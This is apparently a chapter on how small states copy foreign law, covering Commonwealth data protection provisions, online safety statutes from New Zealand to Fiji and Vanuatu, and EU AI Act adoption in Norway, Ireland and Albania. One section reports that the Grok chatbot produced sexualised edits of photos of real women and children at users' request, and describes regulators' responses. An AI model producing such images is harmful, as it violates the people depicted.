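In November 2022, Commonwealth law ministers meeting in Mauritius adopted model provisions on data protection (The Commonwealth, *Commonwealth ministers adopt new model law to strengthen data protection rules*, 2022). These replaced older texts, including a 2002 bill for governments and a 2005 bill for private companies. Experts nominated by member countries settled the content. Two academics at British universities, Orla Lynskey and Judith Rauhofer, compared the existing international instruments and drafted the text (LSE, 2022). The project followed the Commonwealth's usual method for model laws, but its starting point was largely European. Of the 56 members, 41 already had data privacy laws, and Greenleaf found "very significant variations" between them.

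Collins compared the provisions with Jamaica's Act and the GDPR, and found that most of them match the GDPR. Unlike the GDPR, they protect companies as well as individuals, which makes it unclear how to classify a company's data. They also treat data use as unfair if it goes beyond what a person could reasonably expect, or if it causes unjustified harm to a group with a protected characteristic. Collins wants national laws to adopt this test, which could matter for AI systems that disadvantage a whole group without any single decision looking wrong. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator, but the provisions only require it to report in a "timely manner", because regulators may otherwise receive more reports than they can handle.

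Privacy Laws & Business argues in *Commonwealth model data protection provisions the newest international influencer* that the Commonwealth provisions could save work for small Caribbean states, which have few people to weigh the alternatives. But Grenada's new Act, passed six months after the ministers' meeting, left out the usual mechanism for transferring data abroad. Collins doubts that the provisions will make Caribbean laws more alike, since these states already have good texts to copy and lack working regulators. Collins suggests that Caribbean regulators make adequacy decisions about one another, so that data could flow within the region without waiting for decisions from Brussels.

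### When the source changes

Britain repealed *Rights of data subjects and others*, the part of the 1998 Act that contained the clause, on 25 May 2018, more than two years before Jamaica enacted its version. Britain then applied the GDPR and kept a domestic version of it after leaving the EU, but has since moved away from Article 22 as well.

The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, and all its data protection provisions are now in force, according to *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, from the British regulator, the ICO. The Act replaces Article 22 with four new articles. Companies may now generally let a machine make important decisions if they tell people, let them object and provide human review on request. Tight restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one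 with "no meaningful human involvement", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, so a clerk who approves every result without looking does not count as meaningful involvement.

The EU may move partly in the same direction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed GDPR changes that include rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are lawful. A contract could then justify such a decision even if a person could have made it. The Commission also proposed giving companies 96 hours to report a data breach, and requiring a report to the regulator only when the risk to people is high. That would bring the EU closer to the Commonwealth's provisions on breach reporting.

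None of these changes alters the copied laws. If the EU adopts the new Article 22, Barbados will keep the 2016 version, and so have a stricter rule than Germany or France, until its own parliament acts. Its government would first have to notice the change, decide whether it suited Barbados and find someone to draft the amendment. A state without an adequacy decision has little commercial reason to hurry.

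The Crown dependencies have more at stake, because the British and European texts they depend on no longer match. In December 2025, six months after Britain passed its reform, the Commission renewed Britain's own adequacy decision. Jersey could therefore probably adopt the British version without losing access to European data, but it would be relying on a judgement the Commission can revisit at its next review.

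## Who copies whom in online safety law?

Commonwealth countries took their copyright law from Britain and much of their data protection law from Europe, but their laws against online abuse often came from nearby countries. In 2015 New Zealand, with about 5 million people, made it a crime to cause somebody serious emotional distress with a digital message. Fiji had copied much of New Zealand's statute by the time Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, and Vanuatu followed in 2024.

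### New Zealand's ten principles

Under New Zealand's *Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015*, a victim first complains to a government-appointed agency, which tries to settle the matter by advice, negotiation or mediation. Netsafe, a non-profit organisation, has been that agency since 2016. If Netsafe can't settle the complaint, the victim can go to the District Court, which can order the author to take the material down, apologise or publish a correction. The court can also order a website to remove a post or identify the post's anonymous author.

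The agency and the courts must take account of ten "communication principles". A message should not, for example, threaten or harass anyone, make a false allegation or disclose sensitive personal facts. The court can make an order only if someone has seriously or repeatedly breached a principle, or threatened a serious breach, and the breach has caused or is likely to cause harm. It must also respect the rights in New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act, including free expression.

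The criminal offence requires that the author intends to cause harm, that the post would harm an ordinary reasonable person in the victim's position, and that it actually harms the victim. The Act defines harm as "serious emotional distress", and the maximum prison term is two years. A website that hosts the post can avoid liability by forwarding a complaint to the author within 48 hours. The website then leaves the post up if the author objects to removal, and takes it down if the author agrees, does not reply or cannot be found.

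The New Zealand Law Commission had drafted an earlier version in 2012, the *New Media Draft Bill*. It would have created a special tribunal, and it defined harm more loosely, as something that "includes emotional distress". Parliament added the word "serious" and gave the tribunal's role to an existing court. New Zealand's drafters also looked abroad. A note under the offence lists a section of Michigan's penal code for comparison, which uses a similar test of intent, effect on a reasonable person and effect on the victim. An offence in Fiji's law can therefore be traced through New Zealand to Michigan.

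Australia, again included only for comparison, passed its first online safety statute a few months before New Zealand did and relied on a regulator instead of a court. The statute created a commissioner to deal with the cyberbullying of children, and in 2017 Parliament widened the role to cover everyone, according to the Children's Rights Alliance's *Online Safety Regulation in Other Jurisdictions* (2023). Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner can order a platform to remove seriously abusive material within 24 hours without the victim having to go to court.

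### What Fiji and Vanuatu copied

In *State v Vuibureta* (2026), Justice Daniel Goundar of the High Court of Fiji described Fiji's Online Safety Act 2018 as "closely modelled" on the New Zealand Act. Vanuatu, a country of some 330,000 people whose legal system mixes English, French and customary law, followed the New Zealand text even more closely in its *Harmful Digital Communications Act No. 14 of 2024*.

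| | New Zealand, 2015 | Fiji, 2018 | Vanuatu, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "harm" | "Serious emotional distress" | The same | The same |
| Offence of causing harm | Intent, actual harm, and harm to a reasonable person | The same three parts | Intent and actual harm only |
| Longest prison term for it | 2 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| Communication principles | Ten | None | Ten, some reworded |
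| Protection for websites that follow the complaints procedure | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who handles complaints | Netsafe, a non-profit | A government commission | A deputy commissioner in a state authority |

Fiji copied New Zealand's offence but raised the penalty and left out the principles that guide New Zealand's agency and judges. Fiji also made posting intimate images a separate offence in 2018, four years before New Zealand did. Vanuatu's Act contains New Zealand's 2022 wording, so its drafters evidently worked from the amended text.

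Vanuatu's drafters broadened New Zealand's law through small changes. They removed "grossly" from the principle against "grossly offensive" messages and added "political affiliation" to the grounds on which nobody may denigrate a person. A court can act on any breach that causes harm, even if it is neither serious nor repeated, and the victim need not complain to the authority first. The court must still respect the constitution and consider whether the post is in the public interest.

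These changes affect how useful New Zealand's case law will be in Vanuatu. New Zealand's High Court has held that the Act is not a backdoor way to stop the media from publishing a story and that harm alone does not justify an order, as Simpson Grierson's *High Court reset* explains. A judge in Vanuatu could treat that ruling as persuasive authority, but the New Zealand judges could rely on a statutory requirement of seriousness that Vanuatu's Parliament removed.

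Fiji also changed the court, with its Act defining "court" as the High Court, whereas New Zealand uses the District Court. Prosecutors argued that Fiji's lower courts therefore could not try these offences, and three cases stopped while the question was open. The Fiji Times' *High Court rules on jurisdiction* reports that in May 2026, when the Act was more than seven years old, Justice Thushara Rajasinghe rejected the argument and sent all three cases back to the Magistrates' Court.

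### Fiji's commission

Fiji's Online Safety Commission started work in 2019. It investigates complaints and runs education programmes, but it has few enforcement powers. Matairakula (2026), in *Online Safety Act reforms still under legal review*, quotes the commissioner, Filipe Batiwale, as saying that it cannot prosecute and has no general power to make internet providers block websites. It can ask foreign platforms to remove posts but cannot order them to, according to fijivillage's *Online Safety Commission calls for stronger laws and adequate budgets* (2026).

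The commission received 1,377 complaints in 2024 and 1,609 in 2025. About 65% of the 2025 complaints concerned Facebook, Instagram and other Meta services, and more than half were about cyberbullying, harassment or defamation. It had received about 960 complaints by early September 2026 (fijivillage, *Online Safety Commission receives 960 complaints this year, 65% relate to cyberbullying*, 2026), which suggests a somewhat lower total for the year. Batiwale says the cases are getting more serious and now include child exploitation, threats and evidence that disappears quickly. The commission and the police compared records and found 61 matters that the commission had referred for investigation. They are still working out how to tell complainants what happened next.

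The annual budget of Fiji's online safety regulator fell from about F$1.5 million to F$1.1 million. Australia's eSafety Commissioner has had basic funding of about A$42.5 million a year since 2023, which is roughly twice as much per resident but more than fifty times as much in total. The total matters more because a dispute with Meta is no cheaper for a smaller country. Australia's media regulator also has to lend the commissioner staff (ACMA and eSafety, *ACMA eSafety annual report 2024–25*, 2025), so the office did not have to start from nothing.

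Fiji's Act requires regular reviews, but the communications minister admitted in September 2025 that no government had carried one out (FBC News, *Online Safety Act review planned*, 2025).

### Does the Fijian law chill speech?

Critics objected to Fiji's law from the start, and rights groups called it a "Trojan horse" for censorship. The public had just over five weeks to comment on the bill, and the government received 24 submissions, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Controlling the internet in Fiji* (2019). Parliament passed it by 27 votes to 14 in about six seconds, as *Unpacking Fiji internet law narratives* records. The CIVICUS Monitor notes that the first commissioner had just stood for Parliament for the ruling party, FijiFirst, and that she summarized the law's lesson as "if you have nothing nice to say, don't say anything at all."

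Few charges followed, and the criticism faded until 2025, when prosecutors began using section 24, the offence taken from New Zealand, much more often. Nilesh Lal, who runs the civil society group Dialogue Fiji, complained that the offence was vague and open to political abuse. In The Fiji Times' *Dialogue Fiji raises alarm over use of Online Safety Law*, he also pointed out that every opposition member had voted against the Act in 2018, but that many of them were now in government and had not reformed it. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, later supported his call for reform.

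*Vuibureta* shows why the critics worry, although it is not an ideal case for them. In September 2025 a drunk man directed a stream of sexual insults at Lynda Tabuya, the information minister, during a TikTok livestream. Someone shared the video with a Facebook group of about 41,200 members. The man pleaded guilty, and in March 2026 he received an eight-month prison sentence, suspended for two years, and a F$1,000 fine. The video was abuse of a woman in public office, with little that resembled political argument. But Tabuya was also the minister responsible for the Act, and a month later she told Parliament that the commission needed "more teeth" (FBC News' *Govt plans stronger online safety laws by year end* (2026)).

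Fiji had no sentencing guidelines for the offence, so Justice Goundar turned to New Zealand cases. In one of them, *Millar*, the court had started from 18 months for a man who posted naked photographs of his partner with demeaning comments. Goundar followed the foreign cases carefully, yet he chose the same starting point for what looks like a lesser wrong, a single broadcast with no images. He then reduced the term. The Fijian maximum is higher, and he considered the insults particularly serious in Fiji because of the stigma attached to public humiliation. This fits Legrand's view that interpreters give copied words a local meaning.

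The government replies that the harm is real and the present law too weak. Global Voices' *Is Fiji's Online Safety Act a 'Trojan Horse' for online censorship?* (2019) reports that when the government introduced the law in 2018, it cited cyberbullying and stalking and promised a safer internet for women and children. In February 2026, Batiwale reported that 58% of online violations in Fiji were against women and girls, according to FBC News' *Online harm in Fiji is recurring and systematic, says Batiwale* (2026). Both sides can be right. The complaints show that many Fijians want help, but the fear of prosecution is harder to measure because people rarely report what they decided not to post.

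In November 2026 the Fiji Law Reform Commission completed its review, which had looked at the law in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, and gave the attorney-general three draft bills. According to the Fiji Government's *Online Safety Act Review Completed*, the reviewers found that the current system relies too heavily on formal complaints and prosecutions. They want the online safety commissioner to have civil powers to seek the removal of harmful material, and they want clear protection for journalism, academic work and free expression. These changes would move Fiji towards Australia's regulator model and away from the criminal offence it borrowed in 2018, but they would need staff whom the present budget cannot pay for.

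### Britain and Singapore arrive later

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates companies' systems. Platforms and search engines must assess and reduce the risks of illegal use and of children seeing harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The bill once included an offence, similar to New Zealand's, of sending a message likely to cause "serious distress". Ministers dropped it in November 2022 after complaints about free speech. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the Law Commission of England and Wales had designed the offence to replace older British ones.

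Singapore combined several approaches in a system that Fiji could not afford to run. A 2022 law lets its media regulator order platforms to disable access to the worst material, such as content that promotes suicide or terrorism. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 then created a commission for individual victims, which opened on 29 June 2026. It began with five kinds of harm, including stalking, intimate image abuse and doxxing (publishing someone's private details so that others harass them), and eight more will follow, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Online Safety Commission operational from 29 June 2026*. Victims generally report the material to the platform first and go to the commission if that fails, much as in Australia. The Act also gives them new rights to sue.

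### Sri Lanka's false statements

Sri Lanka, with about 22 million people, is included here only as a comparison. Its Parliament passed an Online Safety Act in January 2024, by 108 votes to 62. Ministers said it would protect women and children and help victims of fraud, and parts of it cover harassment and child abuse. But its other parts resemble Singaporean law. They punish false statements that threaten national security, public health or public order with up to five years in prison, and let a commission appointed by the president order their removal.

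The closest model is Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA), which lets ministers order corrections to statements they consider false. Both Acts aim to stop the "financing, promotion and other support of online locations" that repeatedly carry banned statements. Two drafters are very unlikely to have written that phrase independently.

The title of Singapore's law includes the word "falsehoods", while Sri Lanka's government put similar powers in an "Online Safety Act", a title Australia, Fiji and Britain had used for laws about abuse and child protection. This made the powers harder to oppose. Critics of the Act, including the UN human rights office, objected to the powers, not to online safety. Such powers are risky even where institutions are strong. In March 2026, Singapore charged a critic of the government, Jay Ish'haq Rajoo, under POFMA, in what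 Human Rights Watch (2026) describes as the first criminal case since the law took effect in 2019.

The titles of these laws are a poor guide to which provisions they share. Fiji's Online Safety Act takes its most contested provision from a New Zealand statute without "online safety" in its title. Comparing the laws requires checking who decides what is unlawful, whether a court reviews that decision, and whether the law aims to prevent distress to individuals or to protect the government's version of events.

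### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, the largest social media platforms operating in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Parents cannot consent on a child's behalf. Companies face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face none. In January 2026 the government reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This figure doesn't measure how many children were kept off social media, since one child may have several accounts or open a new one with a false age.

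Other governments took up the idea before anyone could know whether it worked.

| Country | People | Legal tradition | Age | Step taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 5 million | Common law | 16 | Member's bill and government promise to legislate, 2025 |
| Norway | 6 million | Nordic civil law | 15 | Draft bill for consultation, June 2025 |
| Denmark | 6 million | Nordic civil law | 15, or 13 with a parent's consent | Agreement between parties, November 2025 |
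| Malaysia | 35 million | Common law | 16 | Cabinet decision, November 2025 |
| Indonesia | 285 million | Civil law | 16, for high-risk services | Regulation in 2025, applied from March 2026 |
| France | 69 million | Civil law | 15 | Vote in the National Assembly, January 2026 |
| Spain | 49 million | Civil law | 16 | Prime minister's announcement, February 2026 |

Five of these seven countries are outside the common law, so legal family did little to limit the idea's spread. Not all of them got it from Australia. France had passed a law in 2023 requiring parental consent for under-15s, though it never took effect because of doubts about its compatibility with EU law. Australia showed other politicians that a democracy could pass such a rule and withstand the platforms' objections. The spread looks more like emulation than learning from results.

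In New Zealand, Denmark and Malaysia, at least, the policy crossed between legal families but its wording stayed within one. New Zealand's bill uses the Australian term "age-restricted" for the users it would exclude and also relies on a duty to take reasonable steps. Denmark chose a different age and let parents consent. Malaysia planned to act through its Online Safety Act 2025, whose regulator published draft codes on risk and child protection in February 2026, according to ARTICLE 19's *Malaysia*.

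### Grok and the images

Generative AI put online safety laws to a very public test in January 2026. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI and built into the social network X. Since late December, users had been asking it to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or nearly naked, and Grok posted the results publicly.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It said the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report harmful images and did not address the risks in Grok's design. On 11 January it restricted access to Grok. Indonesia had blocked Grok the day before, and its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights. Neither country is small, and neither relied on a law written for AI. Indonesia's general rules for online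 services already allowed the government to block them.

Ofcom asked X for an explanation on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January into whether X had assessed the risks to British users, prevented them from seeing illegal images and removed such images quickly. A British investigation takes months, while Malaysia and Indonesia cut off access within days. The slower British procedure gives the company more chance to defend itself.

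On 9 January X limited Grok's image creation in replies on X to paying subscribers, but others could still use the separate Grok app and website. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. It also said it would block Grok on X from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal. Reporters could still produce similar images with the standalone app afterwards.

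Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after the MCMC said X had introduced the required safety measures. Indonesia followed on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises. Ofcom welcomed the changes but continued its investigation. In February it explained that it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created the images, because the 2023 Act does not cover every kind of chatbot. The British government then said it would close the gap.

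It is hard to tell which government's action mattered most. The European Commission and California's attorney general were also pressing xAI, as were advertisers and the press. The block in Malaysia and Indonesia was the fastest penalty, but California is xAI's home state. A small state acting alone would probably have had less effect, because rules are generally hard to enforce against foreign AI companies.

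But X's second change depended on local law, which gives small states a reason to pass their own statutes. If a company blocks an image only where it is illegal, people in a country without a suitable offence stay unprotected, however much pressure larger countries apply. Vanuatu has an offence of posting intimate images without consent, but it copied New Zealand's definition, which covers a recording of a person who is naked, partly undressed or engaged in intimate activity. An AI image made from a photograph of someone fully clothed is probably not such a recording, so the victim would have to rely on the general offence and prove that the poster intended to cause serious distress. A member's bill in New Zealand would extend the definition to synthetic images. If it passes, Vanuatu's Parliament will have to decide whether to copy the change.

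## What do small states bound to the EU AI Act get to decide?

Vanuatu can ignore New Zealand's next amendment, but many small European states have less freedom over the EU AI Act, because the Act's rules come with access to the EU's single market. Ireland, as an EU member, votes on the law and helps to enforce it. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part in the single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) and adopt the market's rules without a vote. Candidates for membership, such as Albania, must align their laws before they join.

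| | Ireland | Norway | Albania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the Act | Yes | No | No |
| How the Act takes effect | Directly, on the EU's dates | After a joint decision with the EU and a Norwegian statute | Through a national law, in full by the day of accession |
| Freedom to change the wording | None | Only adaptations agreed with the EU | Wide for now, none after accession |
| Supervisor of general-purpose models | The European Commission | Still under negotiation | Nobody, unless Albania appoints one |

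### Ireland's vote and Ireland's bill

Most EU laws need the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Ireland has a little over 1% of that population, so its vote matters mainly as part of a coalition. Once the EU adopts a regulation, it applies in Ireland without an Irish statute to copy it. Ireland's common-law tradition therefore did not affect whether it got the Act, whereas legal tradition did affect the spread of the company laws that Spamann traced.

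Under the Act, each member state still chooses its enforcers and gives them powers. According to the Westmeath Examiner's *Government announce Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 would create an independent AI Office of Ireland as the central authority, and give it and other regulators powers to investigate and impose sanctions. Ireland is a fairly rich member with a vote in the EU, yet its government announced the bill only in early August 2026, a year after the EU's deadline for naming authorities and setting penalties.

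Other small members chose differently. Law researchers note in the Universitetet i Oslo's *Høringssvar* (2025), a response to Norway's draft law, that Denmark gave the coordinating role to its digital government agency, Finland to its transport and communications agency, and Luxembourg to its data protection authority. They think Luxembourg's choice puts more weight on the regulator's independence. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the EU Act. The paper concludes that enforcement now tests the single market more than differences between national rules do.

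Ireland has much less power over the AI models of the companies it hosts than over their use of personal data. Google, Meta, Microsoft and several AI developers run their European businesses from Dublin, which makes the Irish data protection regulator the lead authority for many of them under the GDPR. The AI Act instead reserves supervision of general-purpose models for the Commission's AI Office in Brussels.

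Ireland has had more influence by holding office. It holds the rotating presidency of the Council for the second half of 2026. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) records that the Irish presidency chaired the November meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Jean Carberry as the Board's chair. A chair can shape an agenda, but Ireland took over the presidency too late to shape the year's main change to the Act, which the Council had approved two days earlier, on 29 June.

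### How an EU law enters the EEA

An EU law has no effect in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway until the EEA Joint Committee, made up of their representatives and the EU's, adds it to the EEA Agreement.

The governments must first agree that the law concerns the single market, which was not obvious with the AI Act. According to a Norwegian ministry memo of December 2024, published in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, the Commission did not originally mark its proposal as relevant to the EEA. The Council marked it as relevant in December 2022, and a Norwegian working group reached the same conclusion in autumn 2023.

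The two sides then negotiate adaptations, short texts that adjust the law to the EEA. The memo identifies two areas that need them. First, the Act gives the AI Office exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which Norway regards as a transfer of authority to an EU body it does not belong to. Second, police and criminal justice lie outside the EEA Agreement, so the Act's limits on how police use AI do not bind Norway.

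The incorporation of the EU's regulation on crypto-assets offers a precedent for the first problem. The European Commission proposed a role for the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which polices EEA rules in the three countries, alongside the EU's financial supervisors. A similar arrangement for AI would probably have the Authority adopt formal decisions about a Norwegian company, based on work done in Brussels. Because the crypto decision went beyond technical adjustments, the Council had to approve the EU's position before the Joint Committee could act.

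The Joint Committee decides by consensus, and it can exempt a country. The European Commission's proposal on the EU's defence industry programme, for example, left out Iceland and Liechtenstein. Such exemptions are easier for a spending programme than for a product law, because a company that sells AI software in all 30 countries needs the same rules in each.

If a Joint Committee decision requires a change to national law, it waits until the parliaments concerned have approved it. Norway will make its agreement to the AI Act subject to its parliament's approval because the Act requires new legislation and money. Such delays are common. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) reported that in April, 26 of its decisions had been waiting more than six months for these approvals.

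The last step is a national statute. The EEA Agreement requires the countries to take over an EU regulation "as such", so the Norwegian parliament cannot rewrite the articles. Norway's draft law makes the AI Act apply as Norwegian law and adds provisions on supervisors and penalties. The draft is closer to Ireland's bill than to Barbados's data protection law, whose drafters could mix European and British wording.

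Each of the three countries can in theory refuse a law, but the EU may then suspend the related part of the EEA Agreement. Norway announced in 2011 that it would refuse a directive on postal competition, but a new government dropped the objection two years later. Delay is far more common than refusal. The Joint Committee's list of unresolved files still includes a 2003 EU regulation on genetically modified food.

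### What the EU changed in July 2026

Norway was still preparing to adopt the AI Act when the EU changed parts of it, mainly to extend deadlines. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. This was six days before most of the rules on high-risk AI would have started to apply.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
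|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, including social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are talking to a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged, with a short extension for some older systems |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |
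| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's proposal already included the new high-risk dates, but only as the latest possible dates, so the rules could have applied sooner (CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*). The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the ban on sexual images ninth among the prohibited practices and gives "nudification" apps as an example. The ban followed the outcry in January over Grok's pictures of undressed women.

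The EU needed the extra time partly because technical standards, guidance and national supervision were delayed, according to a Norwegian consultation paper described in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026). Without standards for measuring accuracy and human oversight, a company cannot easily show that its recruitment software meets the Act's requirements for them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, is marked as relevant to the EEA, so the Joint Committee has to incorporate the amendments as well as the original Act. The Commission's proposal also gave the AI Office a larger role, which means more powers to divide between the EU and the EFTA Surveillance Authority.

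### Norway's bill

Norway's government wanted to implement the Act quickly so that Norwegian rules would not diverge from the EU's, according to the 2024 memo. On 30 June 2025 the digitalisation ministry published a draft AI law and invited comments until 30 September. It planned for the law to take effect in late summer 2026, at about the same time as the EU's main rules.

The draft named Nkom, the communications regulator, as the coordinating supervisor. It also raised the question of whether Norway should ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a separate treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Norges institusjon for menneskerettigheter, the national human rights institution, supported both the choice of Nkom and ratification in *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025). In its *Høringssvar* (2025), TEK Norge, the technology industry's association, backed the draft's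 aim of combining responsible use of AI with stronger innovation and competitiveness.

The Oslo researchers thought the ministry had paid too little attention to what Norway could still decide. In their view, a country can restrict AI use in particular sectors or give people more rights, even though the Act aims at uniform rules. They pointed to Italy, which had used this freedom.

The researchers' best example is a patient whose scan is read by a medical device that contains high-risk AI. This patient would have no right under the Act to know that AI was involved. The Act lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions, such as those on hiring and credit, ask for an explanation of the part AI played, but this right does not cover AI that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device. The convention requires states to provide relevant information about any AI system that may significantly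 affect human rights. The ministry believed the AI law would be enough to meet the convention, but the researchers disagreed.

Norway also has a choice over policing. The ministry said Norwegian law already prevented police from using live facial recognition in public or using profiles to predict who will commit a crime, because no statute authorised either. The researchers wanted the bans written into law anyway, to make the limits clear. Ireland, a member state, has about as much freedom as Norway on police use of AI, because its treaty exemption from parts of EU police cooperation covers the same articles of the Act.

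Norway missed its timetable in 2026. In August the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, told the news agency NTB that the government would consult on the EU's amendments in the autumn and hoped to present a bill in spring 2027, as Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reports. That schedule depended on negotiations with the EU over adaptations. The second consultation opened on 30 October under a new minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, who said the changes would simplify the requirements and give companies more opportunity to test products.

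### Iceland and Liechtenstein

The AI Act cannot bind Iceland (about 400,000 people) or Liechtenstein (about 40,000) through the EEA until the Joint Committee incorporates it into the EEA Agreement. In the draft conclusions of its May 2026 meeting, the EEA Council (2026), where EU and EEA EFTA ministers meet, still stressed the importance of incorporating the Act. The Act was not on the Joint Committee's list of unresolved disputes that month, which suggests the delay is due more to slow work than to open disagreement.

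At the November 2025 meeting, Iceland's foreign minister, Þorgerður Katrín Gunnarsdóttir, said that Iceland was "often implementing rules that are intended for much larger economies", according to the draft minutes published by the EEA Council (2026). She warned that Europe should not stifle AI with red tape, and pointed out that a system of supervision has basic costs however small the industry it covers. Fa'asau similarly worried that Samoa might lack the experts to run foreign schemes.

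Gunnarsdóttir also wanted common rules, because 30 different regimes would be worse for business. Iceland could gain a vote on those rules by joining the EU, but in 2026 Icelanders voted against continuing accession talks. Weeks later, a Commission official warned Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway to do more to keep up with EU legislation, according to Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard*.

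### Albania copies in advance

Albania, with about 2.4 million people, signed an association agreement with the EU in 2006 that commits it to gradually bring its laws into line with EU law. The government hopes to join by 2030. By the time it joins, Albania must apply the whole AI Act, apart from any transitional periods it negotiates, though it had no vote on the text.

Until accession, Albania can choose what to copy and when. Copying can be slow, and parliament passed a data protection law modelled on the GDPR only in December 2024, more than eight years after the EU adopted the original. In 2023, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that the government would try to speed up the work by using ChatGPT to help translate EU law. Even with a translation, someone has to decide which Albanian office will do the work of each European one.

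The AI Act shows why copying EU law early can be a mistake. A candidate country that had copied the 2024 text word for word, including its dates, would have had to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, 16 months before Germany or France. It would also have copied duties for general-purpose models without the AI Office that enforces them. A candidate could reasonably start with the bans and the rules on chatbots, which need less administration, and leave the rest until accession is close.

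### Influence without a vote

Norway has had several chances to influence the AI Act. It sent the Commission its national position during the public consultation on the 2021 proposal. In September 2024, when the AI Office was consulting on a code of practice for general-purpose models, Tung urged Norwegians to respond, saying they could influence how EU rules treated such models (Digi.no's *Kjøreregler for store KI-modeller*). No published evidence connects any wording in the Act or the code to a Norwegian comment, but the comments may still have had an effect, since drafters rarely record who persuaded them.

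The three countries can also send joint comments to the EU, their most formal channel for giving their views. At the November 2025 meeting, Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis called their views on simplifying EU law "highly useful", though such praise is normal at diplomatic meetings. The Joint Committee's report lists the comments it noted over the next six months. They cover medicines, space, vehicle testing and EU spending programmes, but not the AI amendments that the EU was negotiating at the time. The countries may have raised AI in less formal ways.

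Small non-EU states bound by the Act sit on the AI Board as observers, so they can speak but not vote. They also hear how the member states interpret the Act, which is of some use to a small regulator that must later apply the same rules.

Norway has more power over technical standards than over the law itself. European standards bodies turn the Act's general requirements into test methods and procedures, and a company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. Norway's standards organisation is a full voting member of the main European body. But Røise (2026) reported in *Roper varsko om viktig høring* that in June 2026 the organisation was struggling to get Norwegian companies to comment on AI standards that would soon be settled. The vote is of limited use without advice from Norwegian engineers on how to cast it. Small states may lose influence more often because their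 few experts are busy with other work than because they lack a formal vote.

### Did Norway lose anything by waiting?

Norwegian companies that sell AI systems in the EU must already follow the Act, because it applies to suppliers wherever they are based. Norway's delay in adopting it therefore makes little difference to them. Companies that sell only in Norway have not had to follow the Act so far, although Tung stressed that privacy, criminal and copyright law still apply to AI.

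Waiting also spared Norway's parliament from passing a law built around the 2024 text and then having to amend it almost at once. The delay turned out reasonably well for Norway, although its government had been trying to hurry and the EU's diplomatic service had warned the three countries at the November 2025 meeting against a "wait-and-see" approach to laws the EU was simplifying.

The public has lost the most. Since 2 August 2026, companies in the EU have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and label deepfakes, but Norwegian law gives people no such right. Norwegians will also miss the start of the ban on nudification apps. Some will benefit from the EU rules anyway, because a company may find it easier to label content for the whole of Europe. But Norwegians cannot count on getting the same protection, because X's response to the Grok scandal included a block that applied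 only where the images were illegal.

Norwegian companies could face higher costs from 2 December 2027, when companies from outside the EU that supply high-risk AI there must appoint a representative inside it. Until the Joint Committee incorporates the Act, a Norwegian maker of recruitment software counts as an outsider, just as an American one does. Norway will probably avoid these costs if the bill reaches parliament in spring 2027 and the negotiations with the EU finish that year. If the process takes another year, its companies would have to pay for representatives in a market that the EEA Agreement was supposed to let them treat as their own.

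## Which AI rules have small states chosen to copy?

Norway and Albania will end up with the EU's AI law, but small states outside the EU's reach have to choose a law to copy or do without. Commonwealth governments used to look to Britain first for laws to copy. As of late 2026, neither Britain nor any other large common-law country has a general AI statute, so most small states have borrowed principles and guidance instead.

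### No British statute to copy

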